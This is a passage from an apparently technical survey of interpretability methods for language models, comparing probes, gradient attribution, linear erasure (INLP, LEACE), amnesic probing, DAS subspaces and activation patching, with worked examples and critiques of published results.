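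The **edit-gradient covariance** matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose a latent's strength is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is a quarter of the strength squared. Ablation changes the strength by 0 or −2, and the output's slope at those two strengths is 0 or 1. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average slope of 0.5 gives −0.5. Multiplying the edit by the slope on each prompt and then averaging gives an attribution of −1, because the large edit and the steep slope occur on the same prompts. This pattern is plausible for SAE latents, which are inactive on most tokens and may matter greatly on the few where they are active.

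In the same example, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, so its average effect is −0.5. The probe-implied change matches the effect of full ablation, but the attribution is twice as large. This is because attribution uses the initial rate of change, and the slope falls as the strength approaches zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether gradients predict real interventions better than probes.

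### Predicting real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The prompts covered eleven tasks, including recalling capitals, naming a word's last letter, completing a pattern from examples and two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. They selected most of the latents with FDFI, which scores each latent's importance for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between latents.

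On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the highest-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. Estimates from the gradient were close to both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases of this kind. It therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

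In the broader comparison, the steering test compared each latent's probe coefficient with its attribution per unit of edit. The ablation test removed one latent at a time and compared the actual change in the output with the changes predicted from the gradient and the probe.

| Model | Median attribution as a share of the probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablation, gradient | Correct sign for ablation, probe | Average error for ablation, gradient | Average error for ablation, probe |
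|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task. At the median, probe coefficients were 22 to 36 times as large as the attributions. When Guo and colleagues instead selected the latents with the largest coefficients, those coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of small steering edits.

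Sampling error doesn't explain the difference in size between coefficients and attributions. Guo and colleagues simulated results in which each coefficient equaled its attribution except for noise in the coefficient. None of 20,000 simulations produced a median ratio as small as the real one, in any model. The evidence that coefficients often have the wrong sign is weaker, because noise alone would have produced more disagreements than they observed. They therefore looked at the 141 latent-task pairs for which both quantities differed significantly from zero, and found opposite signs in 27.

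The probes' sign agreement of 17–35% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from random guessing, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a disagreement. Their probes used only the final token position, so if a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, even when ablating the latent at earlier positions affected the answer. For about a third of the pairs on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change although the attribution was not negligible. Nearly all of the latents in those pairs were never active at the final position.

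Averaging a latent's value over positions before fitting the probe largely removed this problem. Even so, attributions were typically only 6–30% as large as the changes the probe implied, and the two differed in sign for 16–54% of the pairs. Position therefore explains part of the probes' poor record, but a mismatch remains even when the probe uses every position.

The gradient also had an information advantage because it came from the same prompt as the ablation, while the probe's slope came from other prompts. Guo and colleagues tested a prediction that used only the average gradient from other prompts in the stratum. Its errors were larger than those of the prompt's own gradient, but still smaller than the probe's in all four models.

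For small steering edits, attribution had the correct sign for all 380 directions with large coefficients, and its size was almost exactly right. This is less surprising given that the edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, since a derivative should predict such small changes. In a more demanding test, each edit matched the latent's maximum natural activation. For the latents chosen by FDFI, attribution still had the correct sign in 95–98% of cases, compared with 65–83% for the coefficient. At five times that edit size, attribution was off by more than half its own value for most of these latents.

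These results support using gradients to predict the effects of modest interventions on a single latent, in short prompts with a fixed answer. They come from one layer per model and strata of at most 11 prompts, and the steering ratio for Llama-3.1-8B uses only 23 pairs. They don't cover long generations or behaviours such as deception, where the relevant output is harder to define. An accurate attribution also doesn't show whether the latent is necessary for the behaviour.

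### Weights and patterns in brain imaging

Researchers who decode brain activity met the same problem before language models became common. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) discuss which analyses suit which goals in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. For instance, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, but a decoder's weights can mislead the surgeon because they depend on noise as well as signal.

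Suppose sensor A records a signal plus some noise, and sensor B records only the same noise. Subtracting B from A recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). B's weight is as large as A's, although B contains no signal. A decoder can also give zero weight to a sensor that contains the signal, as the probe for z did with h2.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how the recorded numbers vary with the decoder's output. For a single decoder, it is

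pattern = Cw / (wᵀCw)

If the signal and the noise are independent and each have variance 1, the pattern for the two sensors is (1, 0), which is correct because only sensor A contains the signal. Guo and colleagues compare the same pattern with the edit in their omitted-variable term.

Similarly, using a difference of means in a language model instead of the weights of a least-squares probe means choosing the pattern over the decoder. For a label with two values, the difference of means is proportional to b, the covariance with the label. Since Cw = b for a least-squares probe, it is also proportional to the probe's activation pattern. In the three-number model, the difference of means is (2, 1.6, 0) and the pattern of the probe for z is (1, 0.8, 0). The pattern better describes where the property appears in the activation, but it still contains no information about the gradient. In this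 model, its largest component is h1, which has no effect.

### Which causal conclusions observation permits

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what researchers can infer about causes from encoding and decoding models. An encoding model predicts brain activity from an experimental condition, and a feature of the activity is relevant if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from the activity, and a feature is relevant if it improves the prediction given all the other features. They also distinguish between conditions that are stimuli, which come before the brain activity, and responses, which follow it. For a language model, stimuli correspond to labels for the input and responses to labels for the output.

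| Finding about a feature | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the condition | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| Does not vary with the condition | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Improves decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Does not improve decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The conclusions for stimuli hold only if the experimenters assign the stimulus at random. The table also relies on the assumption, called faithfulness, that two quantities are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so, and never through a coincidence such as two effects cancelling exactly.

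In the two-sensor example, B improves decoding only because it lets the decoder subtract noise from A, so a feature that improves decoding need not be an effect of the stimulus. For responses, Weichwald and colleagues give a counterexample in which some unmeasured activity affects both feature A and the response, while feature B affects only A. A helps predict the response because they share a cause, and B helps because it explains some of the remaining variation in A. Both improve the decoder, but changing either one would leave the response unchanged. In a language model, the unmeasured cause could be an activation at a token position that the researchers left out.

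Their other counterexample shows that a cause can be useless to a decoder. If B affects A and A affects the response, A may contain everything about B that matters for the response. Adding B then doesn't improve the prediction, although changing B would change the response. This can happen when a probe reads two layers, because the later layer may already contain the result of the earlier layer's computation.

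Weichwald and colleagues draw further conclusions by combining the two kinds of model. If a feature varies with the response but doesn't improve decoding, they conclude that it isn't a direct cause of the response among the measured features. In the three-number model, h1 varies with the output but doesn't improve the prediction once h2 is known, so the rule correctly excludes it. A shorter companion paper, *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015), adds the assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes. With that assumption, we can correctly identify h2 as a direct cause from the same data.

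These successes depend on faithfulness, which small changes to the example would violate. If the activation also contained the unused copy of h2 mentioned earlier, h2 would no longer improve the prediction once the copy was known, and the rule would wrongly exclude h2 as a direct cause. h3 already violates the assumption because it never varies with the output, so a reader relying on the table would wrongly conclude that it is not a cause. SAE dictionaries can contain near-copies, and some latents hardly vary within a given dataset, so both problems are plausible. Setting h2 and its copy to zero separately would show which one produces the answer.

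## Ablation: removing the direction

Ablation tests whether a model still shows a behaviour when its activations no longer vary along a direction. If the behaviour survives, it didn't depend on the direction at the edited layer and token position. If the behaviour disappears, it may have depended on the direction, or the edit may have damaged something else. The right conclusion depends on what the researchers removed, which differs between the standard methods.

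### Removing one direction or one latent

An activation h has the component (u·h)u along a direction u. Subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Every activation then has a value of zero along u, which can be an unusual value. If natural prompts give values between 8 and 12, zeroing removes the differences between prompts, but it also shifts every activation by about 10, to a place where the later layers never normally operate. Researchers can avoid the shift by substituting the average value m:

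h′ = h − (u·h)u + m·u

Zeroing the component tests whether the model depends on it at all. Replacing the component with its mean tests whether the model depends on the component's variation from prompt to prompt, which is closer to testing whether the model uses the direction.

For an SAE latent with strength z_i, direction d_i and average strength m_i, the corresponding edits are

zeroing: h′ = h − z_i·d_i

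mean replacement: h′ = h + (m_i − z_i)·d_i

Zeroing a latent and projecting out its direction can remove different parts of the activation. Suppose latent A is inactive, latent B has a strength of 10, and the cosine between their directions is 0.3. Zeroing A changes nothing, but projecting out A's direction removes 3 units of the activation, all from B. Zeroing therefore tests the latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, while projection tests everything that lies along the latent's direction.

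### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Removing one direction often leaves the property decodable. In the three-number model, projecting out the probe's direction sets h1 to zero, but h2 still matches z on 90% of prompts. To test whether the model can work without the property, researchers have to remove more than this one direction.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the removal. In round i, researchers train a linear classifier with weights W_i on the activations left from the previous round. They then compute

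h_i = P_i·h_(i−1), where P_i is the projection for which W_i·P_i = 0

The projection removes every direction the classifier used. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

Mean projection does the removal in one step. For each class i, it takes the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others,

w_i = μ_i − μ_others

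and projects out all of these differences together. For a label with two values, this removes only the difference of means.

LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues, aims to remove the same linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. For a label with two values, it is

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)]·a

Here μ is the average activation, w is the least-squares probe, and a is its activation pattern, Cw / (wᵀCw). LEACE measures the label's signal with w and subtracts it along a, the pattern in which the signal appears. Mean projection uses one direction for both steps.

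Researchers can use any of the three methods to test whether a model still performs a task once a linear probe can no longer read the property. The three-number model shows how different the results can be. M is again the output multiplied by the original answer, averaged over prompts.

| Edit | h2 where it equalled z | h2 where it equalled −z | M | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | z | −z | 1 | None |
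| Project out the probe's direction | z | −z | 1 | None |
| Mean projection | 0.12z | −1.10z | 0.22 | None |
| LEACE | 0.2z | −1.8z | 0.36 | None |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | All |

After mean projection or LEACE, h2 averages zero for both values of z, so a least-squares probe can't detect z. But h2 keeps its sign on every prompt, and the model's answers depend only on that sign, so they don't change and still match z 90% of the time. Equal averages rule out linear prediction as measured by squared error or logistic loss, but a simple threshold may still predict z. INLP destroys every answer because its second round removes h2 entirely, including the variation unrelated to z.

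### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues combined INLP with a behavioural test and called the method amnesic probing. They removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and measured how often the word-prediction layer still produced the correct word.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes random directions. If this does as much damage as INLP, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second, called selectivity (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's score of the same name), restores the label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each ablated activation, with a different set for each value of the label, and retraining the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage, but if it doesn't, INLP must have removed something else that mattered.

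| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
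| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Word accuracy before any removal was about 94%. Coarse part of speech passes both controls, since random removal barely lowered accuracy and returning the label restored it. The recovered figures exceed 94% because the extra label and retraining raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing is removed. Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that matter for BERT's predictions. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, because random removal lowered accuracy almost as much and returning the label left it 20 points short.

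As with phrase starts, a probe can read phrase ends at this layer, but BERT's word prediction doesn't depend on them. Across the whole table, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction (absolute value 0.085, p = 0.871).

That correlation is weak evidence, because with six properties only a correlation of nearly 0.9 would have been statistically significant. Raw accuracy also makes some probes look better than they are. The probe for named entities, for example, gains only 7 points over guessing the most common label. If we rank the probes by this gain instead, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77. The loss was also larger for every property that had more directions removed, so the ranking of importance may partly reflect how much of the activation INLP deleted.

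In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. Elazar and colleagues repeated them with the word hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, and accuracy before any removal was 57–58%. Removing information about coarse part of speech cut accuracy to 33%, compared with 55% when random directions were removed. Removing information about phrase ends cut it from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. Information about phrase ends may therefore matter slightly when BERT must predict the word from context, although a difference of about one point could be noise.

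### A re-test with more precise erasure

INLP needs many rounds, and each round removes one direction per class. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed one per class, or 12 to 45. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with the random-direction control in brackets.

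| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP failed the random-direction control on two of the three properties, partly because it removed so many directions. A BERT activation has 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and removing 765, the number for fine-grained part of speech, leaves three dimensions. INLP's own directions evidently overlapped enough to leave a little more. When an intervention deletes nearly everything, comparing it with random deletion can't show what the property contributed.

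Mean projection and LEACE passed the control on all three properties, so the re-test supports the claim that BERT uses this information. However, the effects were much smaller with these two methods. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points in the original study and by 21 in the reproduction with INLP, but by 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

INLP seems to do extra damage because it removes more than the property, not because it removes the property more thoroughly. New probes for coarse part of speech scored 34% after INLP, 24% after mean projection and 26% after LEACE, all close to or below the 32% for guessing the most common label. Returning the dependency label raised word accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, so INLP had removed other information that BERT needed. Mean projection and LEACE may also leave nonlinear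 traces of the property that BERT can use but these probes couldn't detect, which could explain some of the difference.

The random-direction control was easier to pass because it removed less of the activation. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for little of the variation in activations, whereas class averages tend to differ along directions in which activations vary a lot. A stricter control would match the amount of activation removed as well as the number of directions.

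The results for individual word types give some further support. When LEACE removed coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, from 88%, while accuracy didn't change on verbs and rose slightly on nouns. The percentages could come from as few as 34 determiners, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the edit clearly didn't disrupt all words equally.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't re-test phrase boundaries, partly because the original data weren't available, but their criticism of INLP doesn't undermine the original phrase-boundary result. INLP tends to remove too much, so if word accuracy stays at 94% even after INLP, a more precise method is unlikely to reveal a large effect.

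### A date probe and a subspace chosen to do damage

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the directions a probe finds for calendar dates with a subspace trained to affect the answer. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days separate March 15th from June 22nd, and the model answered 42% correctly. They then trained a probe to predict a day's position in the annual cycle from the activations at layer 1, using sentences that mentioned each of the 365 days in ten templates. The probe accounted for 98% of the variation in the label (R² = 0.98).

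Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found with DAS lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, on questions that Fadnavis and colleagues hadn't used to train the subspace. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. In three other models, removing a DAS subspace lowered accuracy from 44% or 51% to between 0% and 6%.

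The probe's directions were at an average angle of 88 degrees to the DAS subspace, which is about what we would expect by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine between matched directions is k/d, which corresponds to about 88.3 degrees when k = 2 and d = 2,304. Finding the probe's directions was therefore no help in finding the DAS subspace, though those directions may still have an effect.

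In the same study, the four directions along which activations varied most were at 86.7 degrees to the DAS subspace, yet removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. The cosine of 86.7 degrees is about 0.06, but if an activation has a component of 100 along one direction, removing that component can still change the component along the other direction by about 6. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that the angle limits the effect of ablation, but their proof assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, whereas most of the variation between dates in their data lay in about 12 directions.

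### What the DAS subspace shows

Fadnavis and colleagues describe the training of the DAS subspace inconsistently. In their main text and pseudocode, the objective is to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer while the model runs without the subspace. As written, this would find directions whose removal helps the model. But they report final NLL values between −71 and −119, although an NLL can't be negative, and elsewhere they call the procedure "ablation-maximising". Most likely the sign is reversed, and they maximised the NLL to search for the directions whose removal does the most damage.

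If the distributed alignment search (DAS) subspace was trained to do as much damage as possible when removed, random subspaces are a weak control. They show the effect of removing a typical four-dimensional subspace, while the DAS subspace is the most damaging one the optimiser could find, so a successful search should produce a large gap between them. (DAS more often optimises the effect of patching, where the search can inflate results in other ways.) A better control would be a subspace optimised equally hard for a different task. For example, researchers could train a subspace to disrupt answers to trivia questions and check whether removing it also ruins answers about dates.

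The objective also rewards any other way of making the correct answer unlikely, including making the model stop answering with numbers. After the DAS ablation, none of the model's answers began with an integer, and the NLL rose by 69. A model that had lost the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have an NLL of about 5.9. If the reported figure is correct, the edit pushed the model away from the correct answer, which removing information about dates would not do by itself. The SAE latents closest to the subspace responded to forms of "to be", which also suggests that the subspace plays a role in the format of the answer, although the embeddings closest to it were those of month names.

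Some of the other tests suggest that the subspace has a more specific role. Without it, Gemma still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly, so the edit didn't prevent numerical answers in general. Accuracy on questions about how many items remain after some are taken away fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. On everyday sentences, the ablation changed the model's top choice for the next word in 15% of cases, while random ablations never did. Accuracy on differently worded questions about dates fell from 17.5% to 8.5%, so part of the effect carried over to new wording.

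Removing the DAS subspace also took away more of the activation's length (19%) than removing a random subspace (4%) or the probe's directions (3%). Fadnavis and colleagues argue that a general disturbance can't explain the drop, because removing random directions or the probe's directions caused a drop of less than one point. But those edits disturbed the activation much less than the DAS edit did, so they don't rule out that explanation. Removing 50 SAE directions that tracked the date is a stronger comparison. It took away 58% of the activation's length but caused a drop of only 11.5 points, so the amount removed can't be the whole explanation.

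The experiments support the conclusion that Gemma can answer these questions about as well without the directions its date probe uses at layer 1, and that removing a particular small subspace stops it from answering them. They don't establish that the model calculates durations in that subspace. The probe result is less surprising given that a date probe had an R² of 0.96 even on an untrained copy of Pythia-1.4B.

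### When a used direction seems unnecessary

*How reliable are causal probing interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2025) judges interventions by completeness and selectivity. An intervention is complete to the extent that it removes or changes the target property, and selective to the extent that it leaves other properties alone. Removing only part of the target property can hide a real effect, and altering other properties along with it can create a misleading one.

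Checking whether the removal is complete requires training a new probe afterward. The old probe will fail once its own direction is gone, even if the activation contains the same information in other directions. Ideally, the new probe should also be able to detect nonlinear patterns, because the layers after the ablation can use them. When Fadnavis and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to remove the date, instead of removing the probe's directions, accuracy again didn't fall. This strengthens the negative result, but removing four directions with INLP may not have made the date unreadable. Elazar and colleagues had to remove at least 22 directions for each property.

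Even a complete ablation removes a property only where researchers apply it. Fadnavis and colleagues appear to have edited only the token position just before the answer. If so, the dates remained intact at the tokens that named them, and attention heads in later layers could still have retrieved them. Removing the date from one position would then have little effect, even if the model relied on the same directions at another. To test for such copies, researchers can remove the property at every position, or at several layers together, and compare the combined effect with the effect of each removal alone.

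Backup components create a different problem because they may do nothing until the ablation. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the output. If backup components compensate for about 70% of the loss, the figure mentioned earlier, ablating the head would lower the output by only 0.9. Researchers can detect this by recording the other components' outputs before and after the ablation. They can also hold those outputs at their original values during the ablation, in which case the output would fall by the full 3.

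Measuring only whether the answer changes can also hide an effect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once. In a fully trained Pythia-160M, they found the attention head that did most to suppress the repeated name and replaced its output with an average. Before the replacement, the correct name scored 3.79 higher than the repeated name on average. The replacement reduced this margin by 2.66, but the model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts. In Pythia-1B, replacing the corresponding head reduced the margin by 1.59 and left accuracy at 99%, so someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the head did nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining preference came from backups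 and how much from components that were already contributing.

### When an ablation misleads about the property

Linear erasure removes a direction's whole component, even if that component is only weakly related to the label. Suppose an activation contains only h2, and some label agrees with h2 on 60% of prompts. A probe can then use h2 to predict the label slightly better than chance, so INLP, mean projection and LEACE would all set h2 to its average of zero and destroy every answer. This would show that the model depends on h2, but it would be no evidence that the model uses the label, because erasing any other label correlated with h2 would do the same damage.

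Elazar and colleagues give a linguistic example of this problem. A word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing grammatical role may also remove information about position. Their selectivity control helps by returning the grammatical label to the model, which should restore performance only if BERT can manage without whatever else INLP removed. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because retraining may let the model use the label to compensate for losing something unrelated. A more direct check is to train probes for the correlated properties and test whether they still work after the ablation.

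The replacement value can also introduce information. In the example with Mary and John, replacing an attention head's output with its output on another prompt might insert a third name. An improvement could then come from the new name competing with "John" rather than from the loss of the head's original contribution. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with many different pairs of names and no repeated name. They tested a set of heads this way early in training, when the models still preferred the repeated name. The replacement moved all four models they tested towards the correct name, so these heads were making the models worse at the task.

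The same ablation can have opposite effects at different stages of training. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M's score for the correct name was 0.75 below its score for the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" with random vectors of equal length, across three early layers, which put the correct name ahead by 0.17. At the end of training, the same replacement turned a lead of 3.79 for the correct name into a deficit of 0.34. Using activations from a prompt with a different name in that position gave nearly the same results at both stages, so the effect came from losing the original activations, not from the replacements. Replacing the activations entirely can't show whether the model was using the fact that the name is repeated, the name itself or something else in them.

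## Patching: replacing the direction's value with one from another input

The result of an ablation depends partly on the replacement value. In patching, that value comes from the same model's run on another input. If the two inputs differ only in the property of interest, the researcher knows in advance that the model should answer as if the property had its value from the other input.

### Patching a whole activation

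To patch a whole activation, researchers run the model on a source input and save the activation at one layer and token position. They then run the model on a base input, replace the activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching in an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the output to "Paris", the patched component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

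Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can't overfit. If every route from the input to the output passes through the patched activations, as when researchers patch every token position in one layer, the patched run must give exactly the source's output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this known result as a reference for judging other methods. When researchers patch only some positions, later layers still receive information about the base input from the others, so the effect is usually smaller. It can also be larger, as on a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, where patching two words at layer 14 moved the output by 120% of the difference between the two runs.

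### Counting shapes in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared whole-state patching with probing in a vision transformer. This type of network splits an image into tiles and processes each one as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information for the final classification. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

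In one experiment, one image contained two shapes, A and B, and another contained only A. Copying B's token from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, although A was present in both images. The reverse copy changed the count from 2 to 1. By the middle layers, A's token evidently contained information about the rest of the image.

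Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. The probes recovered the count only roughly from shape tokens in the middle layers, where patching them could flip the model's answer. They were more than 90% accurate on shape tokens in the final layers, where patching them had no effect. For the CLS token, accuracy passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

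The result for final-layer shape tokens is the clearest counterpart of h1. If the classifier takes only the CLS token as input, as is usual in this architecture, information in a shape token after the last layer can't affect the answer, however well a probe can decode it. The middle-layer CLS result is more ambiguous. The model might not use the count already in that token, or later layers might add the base image's count from the other tokens, undoing the patch.

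The probe's task on the middle-layer shape tokens was somewhat different from the patch's, because the probe had to choose among ten counts, whereas the patch only had to move the model from one count to another. Further experiments suggest that these tokens carry a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle, the model's count rose to 2 but never to 3. With four shapes in the source image, copying the rectangle and one square briefly produced a count of 3, but copying the rectangle and two squares never produced 4. A linear probe may also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, while patching transfers everything in the token.

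The patterns held across 20 pairs of images. They show that a whole token can be predictive without having a causal effect, and vice versa, but they don't show which directions inside a token matter.

### Patching along one direction

To patch along a unit vector u, researchers leave the rest of the base activation alone and replace only its value along u:

h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

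For a subspace, they add one such term for each of several perpendicular directions. The direction can come from a probe or a difference of means. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead learns the direction from the effects of patching.

DAS starts with a hypothesis about the task, in the form of a small causal model with named variables. Suppose the hypothesis is that a variable records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesis gives an answer c that the model should produce if that variable took its source value and everything else stayed as in the base input. DAS patches along its current direction and measures the loss

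L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | base input, patched activation)

over N pairs. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to reduce the loss, keeping the model's own weights fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the answer c.

In the original version of DAS, researchers choose the number of dimensions to patch. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns that number too. It learns a mask of values between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each dimension comes from the source.

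A subspace that scores perfectly may still have a different interpretation. The 2023 paper that introduced DAS found subspaces that perfectly matched two variables, one for whether two things are equal and the other for whether one word entails another. The entailment subspace divided into parts that represented the identities of the individual words, but the equality subspace did not.

### How natural a patched activation is

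A patched value has occurred in at least one real run, which may not be true of a value introduced by ablation or steering. The size of the change is also limited, because the edit along u can't be longer than the difference between the source and base activations. These are good reasons to prefer patching for studying what the model normally does.

Taking the patched value from a real input doesn't guarantee that the whole patched activation is natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of the topmost point, (0, r), gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, so no input produces it even though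 each coordinate comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

They also measured the problem in trained networks for difference-of-means patching, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones did from each other. The interventions still produced the intended behaviour with high accuracy, so producing the intended behaviour does not show that the activations stayed natural.

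An unnatural activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the unnatural part can't affect the output. In the three-number model, setting h1 to 0 creates an activation that no prompt produces, but every answer stays the same. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output could still mislead someone studying a layer in between. They call a change "pernicious" only if it activates a hidden route to the output or alters behaviour the experiment doesn't test.

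One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations near natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence between the two without lowering accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the term reduces divergence in general without targeting the harmful part.

### An unused signal and a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues found a way for patching along a direction to succeed although the model doesn't normally transmit the property that way. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the property but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. In the three-number model, h1 is disconnected and h3 is dormant, so consider

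u = (1, 0, 1)/√2

Let the base activation be (−1, −1, 0) and the source activation (1, 1, 0). Their values along u are −1/√2 and 1/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by u gives an edit of (1, 0, 1). The patched activation is therefore (0, −1, 1), and the output is −1 + 2·1 = 1, the same as the source's output. The table compares this with other patches between the same two activations.

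| Patched part | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 1, 0) | +1 |
| h1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| h2 | (−1, 1, 0) | +1 |
| h3 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | +1 |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | (0, −1, −1) | −3 |
| h1 and h3 together | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

Patching h1 or h3 alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum, u, does change it, because the two inputs differ in h1 and the patch adds half of that difference to h3, which affects the output. In the unmodified model, h1 has no effect on h3.

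This direction would pass most of the tests described so far. Its value predicts z perfectly, because h1 does. The model's output even seems to depend on it, since projecting it out changes the activation (1, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1, −0.5), whose output is 0. The output also becomes 0 on the other prompts where h1 and h2 agree, which make up nine in ten of all prompts. Agreement between ablation and patching therefore doesn't rule out the problem. Patching h1 and h3 together exposes it, because both then take the values they naturally have on the source input, and the output doesn't change.

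### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model solves this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a component that processes each token separately, lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

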